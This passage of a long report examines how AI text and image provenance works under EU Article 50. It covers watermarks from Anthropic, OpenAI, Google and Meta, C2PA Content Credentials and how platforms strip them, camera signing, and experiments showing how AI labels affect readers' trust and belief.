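Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". Raschka found this puzzling, because the watermark is applied while the model generates text and needs no retraining, so the company could in principle apply it only for users in the EU. A reader suggested to him that Claude's output may be used in the EU even when the user is elsewhere. For example, if a public relations agency in Boston uses a chatbot to write an article for a Brussels news site, a filter based on the user's location would leave the article unmarked. It is uncertain whether the Act requires a mark in such a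 case, but Anthropic doesn't have to settle that if it marks everything.

Anthropic's watermark and the Commission's Guidelines differ most clearly on translations. Anthropic marks them because Claude chooses every word, while the Guidelines exempt them because a translation is not supposed to change what the author meant. Both positions make sense, since the watermark records which program chose the words and the exemption depends on whether a reader could be deceived about the content. Marking translations is still lawful, but it burdens people who work in a second language, whose own ideas may come back with an AI mark.

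Proofreading is less of a problem than early reports suggested. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned communications teams that merely cleaning up a press release could add an AI signature to it. Anthropic explained two days later that the watermark applies only to the words Claude chooses, so a few corrected commas may leave too little to detect. This agrees with how the method works, since a model that copies out someone's sentence has almost no choice of words. A heavy edit involves more word choices and may leave enough to detect.

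The dispute over code rested partly on a legal misunderstanding. Nemecek and colleagues write that code falls under the same duty of detectability as everything else, and treat the poor detection of marks in code as providers falling short of that duty. But the Commission reads the law as not requiring providers to mark code, so the users who objected most loudly were objecting to something the Commission hadn't required. A court could disagree with that reading, because Article 50(2) mentions only "text".

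Users cannot turn the watermark off. Anthropic would probably breach the Act if it let EU users do so for everything, but it could more safely let them do so for exempt uses such as translation and programming. However, a coding assistant also writes documentation and emails, so the software would have to distinguish exempt requests from others and would sometimes get it wrong.

### OpenAI's reversal

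OpenAI had faced the same decision earlier and chosen not to watermark ChatGPT's text. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal revealed that the company had built a watermark and a detector for it. Both had been ready for about a year, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, but the company was divided over whether to release them.

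OpenAI gave several reasons for its caution. People could get around the watermark by rewording the text with another model. At ChatGPT's scale, even a low false-positive rate would produce many false accusations. Detection might also disadvantage non-native English speakers most, since they rely more on AI to help them write.

There was also a commercial reason. According to the Journal, nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed in 2023 said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. In a separate survey that OpenAI commissioned, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one. The results are compatible because the general public would mostly be reading AI text, while the tool would expose ChatGPT's users.

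The 30% figure looks like strong support for a mandate, because a common rule removes the unmarked rival. But it measures what people said they would do. For a few weeks in 2026, the situation in the survey actually arose, with Anthropic committed to a watermark and ChatGPT still without one. If Anthropic's account is right, its cancellations didn't rise. (People could also have kept their subscriptions and used Claude less, which a count of cancellations would miss.)

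On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would watermark text after all. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, it attributes the step to the AI Act and still calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". The method, textGrain, also puts a statistical signal in the choice of words. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, describes how the company planned to introduce it:

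- ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, would start to watermark text for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks, on free and paid plans alike.
- Companies anywhere that build products on certain OpenAI models could switch the watermark on, but it would stay off unless they did.
- Approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector, which reports whether it finds the mark and nothing about the user.

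OpenAI said explicitly that the watermark would not be a global default, which makes its conduct better evidence of the law's effect than Anthropic's. The company had a working watermark in 2023, left it unused for three years, and then introduced one by default only where a law required it. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the company hasn't said whether it will do the same elsewhere. On 6 November, a guide to text watermarks from the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) still described the EU rollout as under way.

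The opt-in for other companies' products is the weakest part of OpenAI's plan. A small European firm that runs its own app on an OpenAI model is usually the app's provider and responsible for marking its text. If nobody at the firm knows about the setting, the text goes out unmarked. The Maastricht audit found a similar problem with images, where watermarks failed to carry over to other firms' apps. Anthropic marks text by default, which avoids this problem but also marks text for customers who have no legal need for it.

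In OpenAI's own tests on psychology texts, the detector found about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens and 95% of those of 400, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. Rijo notes that OpenAI claims textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for the comparison. Nemecek and colleagues measured about half the 80% rate for SynthID-Text at 200 tokens, but they used other models and prompts, so the results don't show that textGrain is better. OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source, which would let outsiders compare the methods under the same conditions.

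### Text from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral

Google has the longest record of watermarking and has published much more about its method than Anthropic or OpenAI has about theirs. Google says its watermark now covers both the Gemini app and its service for developers.

Meta researchers released a text watermark, *TextSeal*, in May 2026. They made the code public and cited EU marking rules as one of their motives. Human raters made 6,000 comparisons in five languages and saw no difference in quality. TextSeal can also identify which passages of a document carry the mark, even when most of it is human writing. In a newspaper article, it could find one pasted AI paragraph that a single score for the whole article might miss. But the release doesn't show that Meta's chatbot uses TextSeal, and the marks that InfoQ described at Meta in August were for images.

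Much less is public about Microsoft and Mistral. Text from Claude models carries Anthropic's watermark when customers use them through Microsoft's Foundry cloud service, and OpenAI has been working with cloud partners on a similar option, but neither arrangement covers text from Microsoft's own models. Microsoft and Mistral both signed the provider section of the Code, but signing doesn't prove that their text is marked, and readers can't check without a detector.

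## Content Credentials: signed metadata on images and what platforms do with it

Images travel as files, so unlike text copied from a chat window, they can carry signed metadata. The Code of Practice requires this metadata on images but names no standard for it. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's criteria, so in practice "signed metadata" means Content Credentials. IPTC is not quite neutral, since these credentials use its vocabulary for describing where a picture came from. The Code also encourages richer metadata, which IPTC interprets as a reference to CAWG, an add-on format in which publishers can record further details about a picture.

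### Statements, a hash and a signature

When someone makes an image with a tool that supports the standard, the tool does four things:

1. It writes a list of statements about the file, such as the time and the software used. One statement is compulsory, namely whether the tool created the file or opened an existing one. For an AI image, C2PA prescribes the entry "created" and a code meaning that the picture came from a trained model.
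2. It computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents, and adds it to the list. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
3. It signs the list with a private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms whose key that is. Secure websites identify themselves to browsers with the same kind of certificate, as C2PA (2025) points out in a white paper.

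C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the whole package a manifest. To check it, a program called a validator recomputes the picture's hash, compares it with the listed hash, tests the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

An editing program that supports the standard adds a new manifest and keeps the earlier one as an "ingredient", so a collage can carry the history of each of its parts. But the finished file doesn't usually contain the original pictures, and without them nobody can recompute their hashes. The program therefore checks each ingredient when the user imports it and records the result, which later viewers have to trust. The history can also omit edits. If someone crops the picture in a program that ignores the standard and then reopens it in one that supports it, the next signer implicitly vouches for the crop, as C2PA explains.

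### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key made these statements and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. It doesn't show that the statements are true, and C2PA doesn't assess whether they are. A camera can validly sign a photograph of a staged accident. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, concludes that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded.

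A credential from an AI company does not prove that AI made the picture. Anthropic attaches one to supported files that Claude has processed, so a photograph that someone only converted with Claude could carry one.

Even the narrower guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. They found that validators sometimes disagree about the same file, that some accept revoked certificates, and that a validator may display a wrong date without detecting the error. The standard also lets a tool leave parts of a file, such as the location, outside the signature's protection. Credentials can also expire. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project passed the check in January 2025, but the same file failed it a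 year later.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures for now. Their advice matters much more when someone uses a credential to prove that a photograph is real than when it marks an AI image, because most people have no reason to forge a statement that their own picture is artificial.

### One picture from generator to screenshot

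Suppose the campaign consultant asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of the town's hospital with boarded-up windows. She trims it in an editor, adds the letters "AI" in a corner because it is a deepfake of an existing place, and posts it. A reader takes a screenshot and sends it to his family. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), ChatGPT's images carry both a Content Credential and, since May 2026, Google's SynthID watermark for images. The three signals fare differently along the way:

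| Step | Content Credential | Invisible watermark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the picture | Depends on how she saves it | Survives | Not there yet |
| Trimming it in an editor | Survives if the editor supports the standard | Probably survives | She adds it here |
| Posting it on a platform | Usually gone from the public copy | Probably survives | Survives |
| Taking a screenshot | Gone | Probably survives | Survives unless someone crops it out |

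A credential can disappear before anyone edits the file. In a quick test with OpenAI's Sora video app, The Decoder found that the download button preserved the credential, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" saved the same video without it. An editor that doesn't support the standard may drop the credential when it saves the file, or leave the old one in place with a hash that no longer matches the edited picture.

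The platform then makes its own copy of the upload, usually without the credential. A screenshot has no credential either, because the reader's phone creates it as a new file. A screenshot of the picture alone also omits any notice the platform displayed beside it. Only the letters that the consultant put into the image remain.

The watermark is the most durable of the three because it is part of the pixels and, unlike the letters in the corner, can't be seen and cropped out. Young and colleagues rate watermarks, but not signed metadata on its own, as resistant to removal by platforms. They rate neither as resistant to deliberate attack, and they cite research in which AI editing tools broke watermarks designed to survive ordinary distortions. There is less independent evidence on deployed image watermarks. In a small but encouraging test by NewsGuard, Google's Gemini chatbot recognised all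 five images from Google's own generator after the visible watermark was removed.

The reader's family can upload the screenshot to OpenAI's public checking tool, which looks for both the credential and the watermark. This works only if they suspect the picture came from OpenAI. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because the signals may have been lost before the upload.

If an image loses its credential, C2PA allows a watermark or fingerprint to link it to a copy stored online. The watermark needs to hold only a reference number, and the stored record supplies the details. Young and colleagues consider this combination the most promising. They recommend that public checking tools show a picture's origin only when they can validate a credential, either in the file or recovered this way. However, someone has to keep the online stores running for years, and the industry hasn't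 yet settled how.

### How often platforms label AI images and videos

Discarding credentials would matter much less if platforms first read them and told users what they contained. Several large platforms have promised to do so. The Washington Post tested this in October 2025 for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), posting a Sora video on eight platforms with the default settings. The video's credential included the phrase "Created using Generative AI". All eight platforms removed the credential, and only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The notice called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

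One video is enough to show that a platform strips credentials, because the platform's software probably treats similar uploads alike, but it can't show how often the platform labels AI content. The test was also slightly unfair to Meta and Pinterest, which had promised to use this metadata to label images but not videos.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test in the same month. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

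Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos that it made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator reports these shares of correctly labelled content:

| Platform | Labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) |

All the platforms except Instagram had improved since October. LinkedIn's 67% depended on which company a picture came from, so it is not the chance that LinkedIn would recognise any given picture. IPTC explains that LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised OpenAI's and Meta's content but not Google's.

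Most of the misses were compatibility failures. OpenAI and Google both used C2PA, but in different versions, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler one. Meta's AI tool wrote the same information into ordinary, unsigned photo metadata, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't check. Instagram seems to have read the unsigned metadata but not C2PA, even though its parent company, Meta, sits on C2PA's steering committee.

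Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to fix this and lack only the will. The results mostly support that view. LinkedIn's perfect score on two companies' content shows that a platform can read the credentials reliably, and checking one more metadata field is a small job by comparison. But the outcome also depended on which device Indicator uploaded from, so the platforms were not responsible for every failure.

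These audits tested an easy case, as Indicator itself notes, because the content came from well-known companies and nobody had tried to hide its origin. They measured how many AI items the platforms labelled but not how many genuine photographs they labelled by mistake, so a platform could score 100% by labelling everything.

Both audits also took place before Article 50 began to apply. The most comprehensive test since then, which Indicator and WITNESS published on 12 August 2026, examined the generator companies' detectors rather than the platforms' labels. Seven of the 13 companies had no dedicated public detector, and only one of the available detectors identified all of its own company's images. The test ran in the first days of the new rules, and existing systems had until December to comply in the EU. California's law, which took effect on the same day as Article 50, gave large providers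 no such delay.

*Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a later study of Facebook and Instagram adverts from 509 brands. A detector flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI media, and only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed it. The study comes from Resemble AI, which sells AI detection and benefits from the impression that labels don't work. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 34,000 other files, about 340 of the 3,379 would be false alarms, which would barely change the result. Article 50 required labels only on the deepfakes among the adverts. The study classed 70% of the AI media as built to look real, which is a rough upper limit for the share that were deepfakes.

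The March figures may now be too low because platforms have continued to change their systems. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 and expanded its detection of AI content, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X was testing automatic detection and labelling of AI posts in November.

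### Why platforms may discard the marks

None of the misses in these audits would have breached Article 50, even after August, because it places no duty on hosts. The Commission only encourages them to preserve marks. The Code's rule against removing metadata doesn't cover copying by signatories' social networks, because it binds signatories only when their AI systems transform a picture.

Under the law, the deployer is responsible for making up for this as far as possible. The European Commission expects deployers who publish through others to take proportionate measures so that the audience still sees the label, for instance by setting conditions in their contracts with distributors. A broadcaster can negotiate such conditions, but the consultant can't negotiate with Instagram, so her practical option is to put the label into the picture itself.

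California has chosen differently. According to Young and colleagues, large online platforms there will have to do the following from January 2027:

- detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard
- keep this data, as far as technically feasible
- tell users when it reliably shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it
- let users inspect the data.

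Article 50 doesn't require platforms to offer all this in Europe, but a platform that builds it for California could do so at little extra cost, and the EU would then benefit from California's rule.

Young and colleagues also warn that the "widely adopted" standards in the Californian wording may include unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit, so platforms could display false information about a picture's origin. IPTC, by contrast, recommends that AI tools write both signed and unsigned metadata so that more platforms recognise their output. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. An unsigned "made with AI" field helps identify the many images whose makers have nothing to hide, but an unsigned "taken with a camera" field is nearly worthless because anyone who wants to deceive can type it in. A platform could add an AI label based on either kind of metadata, but require a valid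 signature before presenting an image as a real photograph.

### Signing real photographs instead

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that stripping metadata from AI content remains worthwhile unless viewers treat missing metadata as suspicious in itself, and that they can do so only if all content, real and synthetic, carries provenance data.

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its photographs, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon, Canon and Google have since released cameras or phones that do the same. The incentives are better than with AI marks, because photographers who want people to believe a picture have good reason to keep its signature. Signatures can also be used to rebut false claims that real footage is fake, which marks on AI content cannot do. Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, recalls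 that such claims about footage from Syria led the organisation to start building its own camera tools about 15 years ago.

A signature is only as reliable as the camera that produces it. Golaszewski and colleagues describe how someone got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one widely used validator still reported the signature as valid. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence results and that signing has to happen in secure hardware.

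In September 2026, Apple introduced Reference Image, a design meant to solve this problem, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) criticises the C2PA approach for adding metadata only after capture, when compromised software may already have altered the picture. With Reference Image, the photographer switches on a special mode, and the image sensor signs the raw pixels before any other part of the phone can change them. The phone also collects cryptographic timestamps from Apple before and after the shot, which prove that the photograph was taken between those times.

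Raw sensor data isn't viewable, so the photographer can later send the negative to Apple's servers, which check its signature, develop the picture with minimal processing and sign the resulting reference image. The phone also keeps the ordinary photograph, and if the photographer edits someone out of it, that person remains in the reference image. All reference images carry the same Apple signature, so outsiders can't tell whether two came from the same phone.

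Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls the feature the most reliable method yet for ensuring that a photograph shows reality. Apple had briefed him before the launch. He also notes that a genuine sensor can take a genuine photograph of a screen that displays a fake. Apple's technical description doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for this. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers raised the same objection in online discussions and pointed out that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's own cloud.

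The larger difficulty is that as signing becomes more common, real pictures from people whose devices don't sign can look more suspicious. Suppose 1,000 pictures of a protest are circulating, 900 real and 100 fake, and only real ones can carry a valid camera signature. If 2% of the real pictures are signed, 882 real pictures and 100 fakes are unsigned. About one unsigned picture in ten is then fake, roughly the same share as among all the pictures, so a missing signature is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. If 95% of the real pictures are signed, only 45 real pictures are unsigned, and about seven in ten unsigned pictures are fake.

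So the more useful camera signatures become, the worse they are for a witness whose old phone can't sign pictures. A government that wants to dismiss her genuine picture can argue that unsigned pictures are more likely to be fake. Asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe" and says it doesn't intend to create a two-tier system. But its intentions won't prevent one if most trustworthy pictures end up signed. Young and colleagues recommend more research on display and media literacy to protect genuine pictures without credentials, which is sensible but unlikely to be enough.

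For now, few photographs are signed. Apple's mode is optional, works only on the main camera of two phones and has to be on before the photographer takes the picture, which someone who witnesses sudden violence may not have time for. From 2028, California will require makers of new cameras and phones sold there to offer users the option to include provenance data, while Article 50 contains no rule on real photographs. Platforms that strip credentials from AI images can just as easily strip them from a news photographer's signed picture, which may then look the same in a feed as an unsigned one.

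## Experiments on readers: what AI labels do to trust and belief

Suppose the consultant labels her hospital clip as the law requires. The label helps voters only if they notice it, understand it and adjust their belief in the clip by roughly the right amount, without concluding that everything unlabelled is real. Researchers have tested each of these steps, mostly in online surveys and mostly before Article 50 applied. They tested visible labels, because a hidden mark reaches viewers only when a platform or detector turns it into something they can see.

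### Noticing the label

People who notice an AI label usually learn something new from it. In a pretest for *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement*, a study of young TikTok users, only 17.3% recognised without help that a realistic clip of a reporter was AI-generated.

Most experiments make the label hard to miss, so they reveal little about how often people would notice one in ordinary life. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, displayed a warning on its own for at least five seconds before a video. They caution that real labels are often subtle and may go unnoticed. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, used a more realistic small banner below the picture. Some of their respondents said they missed it at first glance, even though they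 saw only one post.

For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) held online discussions with 18 people from the EU and the United States in late 2024 and early 2025. Most said that AI labels had played no significant role in their time online, and some had never heard of them. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is, but the finding is plausible because platforms' labelling is patchy.

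Better label design could help. The trade outlet TV Technology reports that in an advertising study of 900 Americans, all four label formats made viewers more aware that AI had created an advert, without hurting the advert's performance. Advertisers would welcome that result, and people in a survey probably pay more attention than people watching at home. In an article from Copenhagen Business School, Michael Wessel accuses many platforms of deliberately making their labels easy to overlook. The study discussed there examined how users respond once they notice a label, so it isn't evidence of the platforms' motives.

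The effects in the rest of these experiments are therefore probably larger than the same labels would have in a busy feed.

### What "AI-generated" means to readers

The label required by Article 50 describes how content was made, but readers also draw conclusions from it about accuracy. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label, and participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

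Readers seem to have been sceptical because they imagined an article written entirely by AI with no human supervision. In one experiment, the researchers gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated". According to The Decoder, the scepticism appeared only when participants got no definition or one that described AI as doing most of the work.

For news text in the EU, the readers' assumption may prove fairly accurate, because properly reviewed articles don't need a label. This holds only if publishers label only what the law requires, and it doesn't hold for deepfakes.

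Some of the reaction to AI labels has little to do with accuracy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less because others saw that use as less legitimate, even when the others had already suspected it. It also describes a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful if they believed an AI had made them.

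### Process labels and risk labels

A process label, such as "AI-generated", states how content was made, while a risk label, such as "may mislead", warns about what the content may do. Article 50 requires process labels, but much of the public concern about deepfakes is about being misled, and how content was made often doesn't show whether it is misleading. Article 50 could require a label on a realistic AI-generated image of a hospital that illustrates an accurate article, but never on a genuine photograph of a closed ward in another country that accompanies a false article.

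Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two kinds of label in surveys of 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each person saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task and then rated how strongly they believed the post's claim.

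Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan ran a similar experiment with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025 (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*). Each person saw 12 posts, six with AI images and six with real news photographs. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, and a control group saw no labels. Participants rated whether the events in the pictures had really happened.

| Label | Kind | Survey | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
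|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | Process | US, October 2023 | −0.14 |
| "False" | Risk | US, October 2023 | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | Between the two | US, October 2023 | −0.27 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | Both | US, December 2023 | −0.34 |
| "AI-generated" | Process | Germany, 2025 | −0.27 |
| "Misleading", with a note that AI made it | Both | Germany, 2025 | −0.28 |

A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ from one another. If the answers follow a bell curve, a change of −0.14 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a change of −0.34 moves them to about the 37th. These shifts are modest, and most people who believed a post without a label would also believe it with one.

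In the American surveys, wording that hinted at deception worked better than a plain statement about AI, although the difference between "AI-generated" and "False" was not statistically significant. The German survey found no difference between its two labels, but both disclosed the use of AI, so it was not a clean comparison. The question also suited the process label unusually well, since knowing that a picture is AI-generated nearly settles whether it shows a real event but says much less about whether the claim beside it is true.

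People partly recognise this distinction. The Americans found "AI-generated" much more helpful than "Misleading" for understanding how an image was made. But on average they also said that "AI-generated" helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, which the label doesn't indicate.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post. In the first American survey, the three labels that didn't mention AI all made people less likely to say they would share or like a post. Wittenberg and colleagues note that the AI label's lack of effect could be an advantage if the purpose is only to inform people, since a process label also goes on harmless content. It is a drawback if the purpose is to slow the spread of fakes. In the TikTok study, the label made young viewers more inclined to keep watching, apparently out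 of curiosity.

A practical problem with risk labels is that someone has to decide that the content is misleading. A platform can add a process label automatically when it finds a mark, so marking makes process labels much easier to apply. However, these labels were the weaker ones in the American results.

### True claims lose credibility too

A label that makes people doubt a claim is useful only if the claim is false. Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading posts, so any loss of belief counted as a success. Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed a survey to test whether labels also make people doubt true claims. Their 1,354 participants, about half from the EU and half from the United States, judged news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. A control group saw no labels. Two treatment groups saw labels, but in one of them some labels were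 missing or wrong.

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **AI image** | Believed less often, a mistake | Believed less often, an improvement (correct answers rose from 82.1% to 84.9%) |
| **Human-made image** | No significant change | Believed more often, a mistake |

With labels in use, about 28 more people in every 1,000 correctly judged a false claim shown with an AI image. But labels also led to errors, and across all posts participants became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. This loss was tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that labels brought no general improvement than that they did general harm.

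The result also depends on the mix of posts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues used equal numbers of all four kinds, unlike any real feed. The improvement in the table matters most if most realistic AI images in the news accompany false claims, but the loss of belief in true claims becomes more important if publishers increasingly replace stock photographs with AI images.

Other experiments also found that labels reduce trust or belief in true content. Altay and Gilardi found this effect with headlines. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, found that labels lowered belief even in true posts. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which the label reduced trust in correct science posts and raised the credibility of false ones. The increase for false posts is inconsistent with the larger studies of images and headlines,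 so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Suppose every word of the fake speech in the consultant's clip comes from the candidate's published plan. A voter who sees the label correctly learns that the speech never took place, but the label may also lead her to doubt the candidate's real plan to close the hospital.

### Labels and political arguments

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), based on a nationally representative sample of British adults, found that an AI label made people rate content as less accurate and less interesting but didn't reduce their support for the policy it promoted.

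In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly. They asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as importing medicines or letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after they read a message in favour written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author.

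The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People told that an AI was the author were persuaded about as much as those who saw no label, although 94.6% of them believed it. The estimated difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). A large protective effect is therefore unlikely, because even at the lower end of that interval the label would have removed less than a fifth of the persuasion.

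There are limits to how far this finding generalizes. Gallegos and colleagues chose issues on which few people have firm opinions, and they asked for arguments based on evidence. The phrase "expert AI model" may also have made the author sound more competent than "AI" alone would. Older participants were less persuaded by the message when it came from an AI than from a human expert. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, includes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. But Gallegos and colleagues recorded whether people changed their minds, which is a better measure of persuasion than their opinion of an argument.

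It is not obvious that readers should have been less persuaded, since a sound argument for importing medicines is just as sound if a machine wrote it. The finding is mainly a problem for those who hope that labels will protect the public from organised, large-scale AI-written advocacy, because it suggests that people would read the label, believe it and still be persuaded.

### Deepfakes that influence people who know they are fake

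A video of a fake confession gives viewers no evidence once they know that nobody confessed. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people disregard such a video. In two experiments, Americans watched a fictional local official apparently admit to taking a bribe. In a third, British participants watched a vegan influencer apparently confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. In the bribery experiments, a control group saw a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession.

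This is the share of each group who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason:

| Experiment | Participants | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession drowned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, 2022 | 175 | not tested | 53% | 12% |
| Bribe, 2023 | 275 | 86% | 47% | 10% |
| Eating meat, 2024 | 223 | 88% | 56% | not tested |

In the 2023 experiment, the deepfake raised the share by 76 percentage points over the control group when viewers saw no warning and by 37 points when they saw one, so the warning removed about half of the video's influence. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the remaining influence. In the 2022 experiment, 28 of the 52 people who read the warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the official was guilty.

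The groups were small, with only 34 people in the warned group in 2023, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that using a fictional official is a problem, because participants knew almost nothing about him apart from the video. Some may have treated the confession as part of a story they were supposed to judge. People would have other information about a real politician.

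Spearing and colleagues found the same pattern in two British experiments with 1,250 participants each. People read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-generated witness name a local politician as the driver. Some viewers were warned that the video was AI-generated and "likely to be false", which is more than Article 50 requires. They still considered the politician guiltier than people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and the convictions cut the video's influence by only about half, compared with an unwarned group who heard that the witness was a respected doctor.

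Deepfakes may not damage a politician's reputation for long. PsyPost describes research in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, though that is much less reassuring when a deepfake appears in the last few days before a vote.

A specific warning is better than none. But if warned viewers retain about half of the effect under good conditions, labelling a harmful deepfake and leaving it online solves only part of the problem. Höltervennhoff and colleagues argue that platforms should prioritise removing harmful content, and they criticise Meta's decision to label some of it instead.

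### When a missing label looks like proof

Labels can also change how people see unlabelled content. If some pictures in a feed carry an AI label, viewers may assume the rest are real. Researchers call this the implied-authenticity effect, after a similar effect with fact-checks, where warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem truer.

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how labelling some images affects how authentic people judge unlabelled ones to be. People who had seen labels rated unlabelled images as more authentic, by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.057 standard deviations). This rise was about a fifth the size of the 0.091 drop for labelled images. It was clearer for real photographs, where it is harmless or even welcome, than for unlabelled AI images, where it was 0.011 and not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to establish that the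 two effects differ.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how complete labelling must be to do more good than harm. If labels lower belief in each labelled AI image by 0.091 and raise it by 0.019 for each unlabelled one, average belief in AI images falls once platforms label more than about 17% of them. With the lower figure of 0.011, the threshold is about 11%. Instagram's 14% in Indicator's March audit lies between the two, and the other platforms were well above both. (The estimate assumes that the spillover stays the same at any level of coverage. Pawelczyk and colleagues always labelled half of the AI images, so they couldn't test this.)

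Two larger studies had similar results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe a false claim with an AI image when the image lacked its label. More worryingly, labels made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made photographs. Those photographs were not AI-generated, so the absence of a label gave no information about whether the claims were true. Wittenberg and colleagues cite Altay and Gilardi's work on headlines as a possible exception.

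It is reasonable to trust unlabelled images somewhat more when platforms label AI-generated ones. If one image in ten is AI-generated and platforms label half of those, the share among the unlabelled images falls to about one in twenty. But companies and hobbyists with nothing to hide will label their images or leave the marks in place, while someone faking a bank's video call won't, so the labelled half won't be random. As marking spreads, viewers should come across fewer unlabelled AI images, but those that remain may be more convincing and more likely to be malicious.

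Even if everyone obeys the law, readers who assume that unlabelled content is human-made will often be wrong, because Article 50 does not require visible labels on private jokes or on articles that an editor has reviewed.

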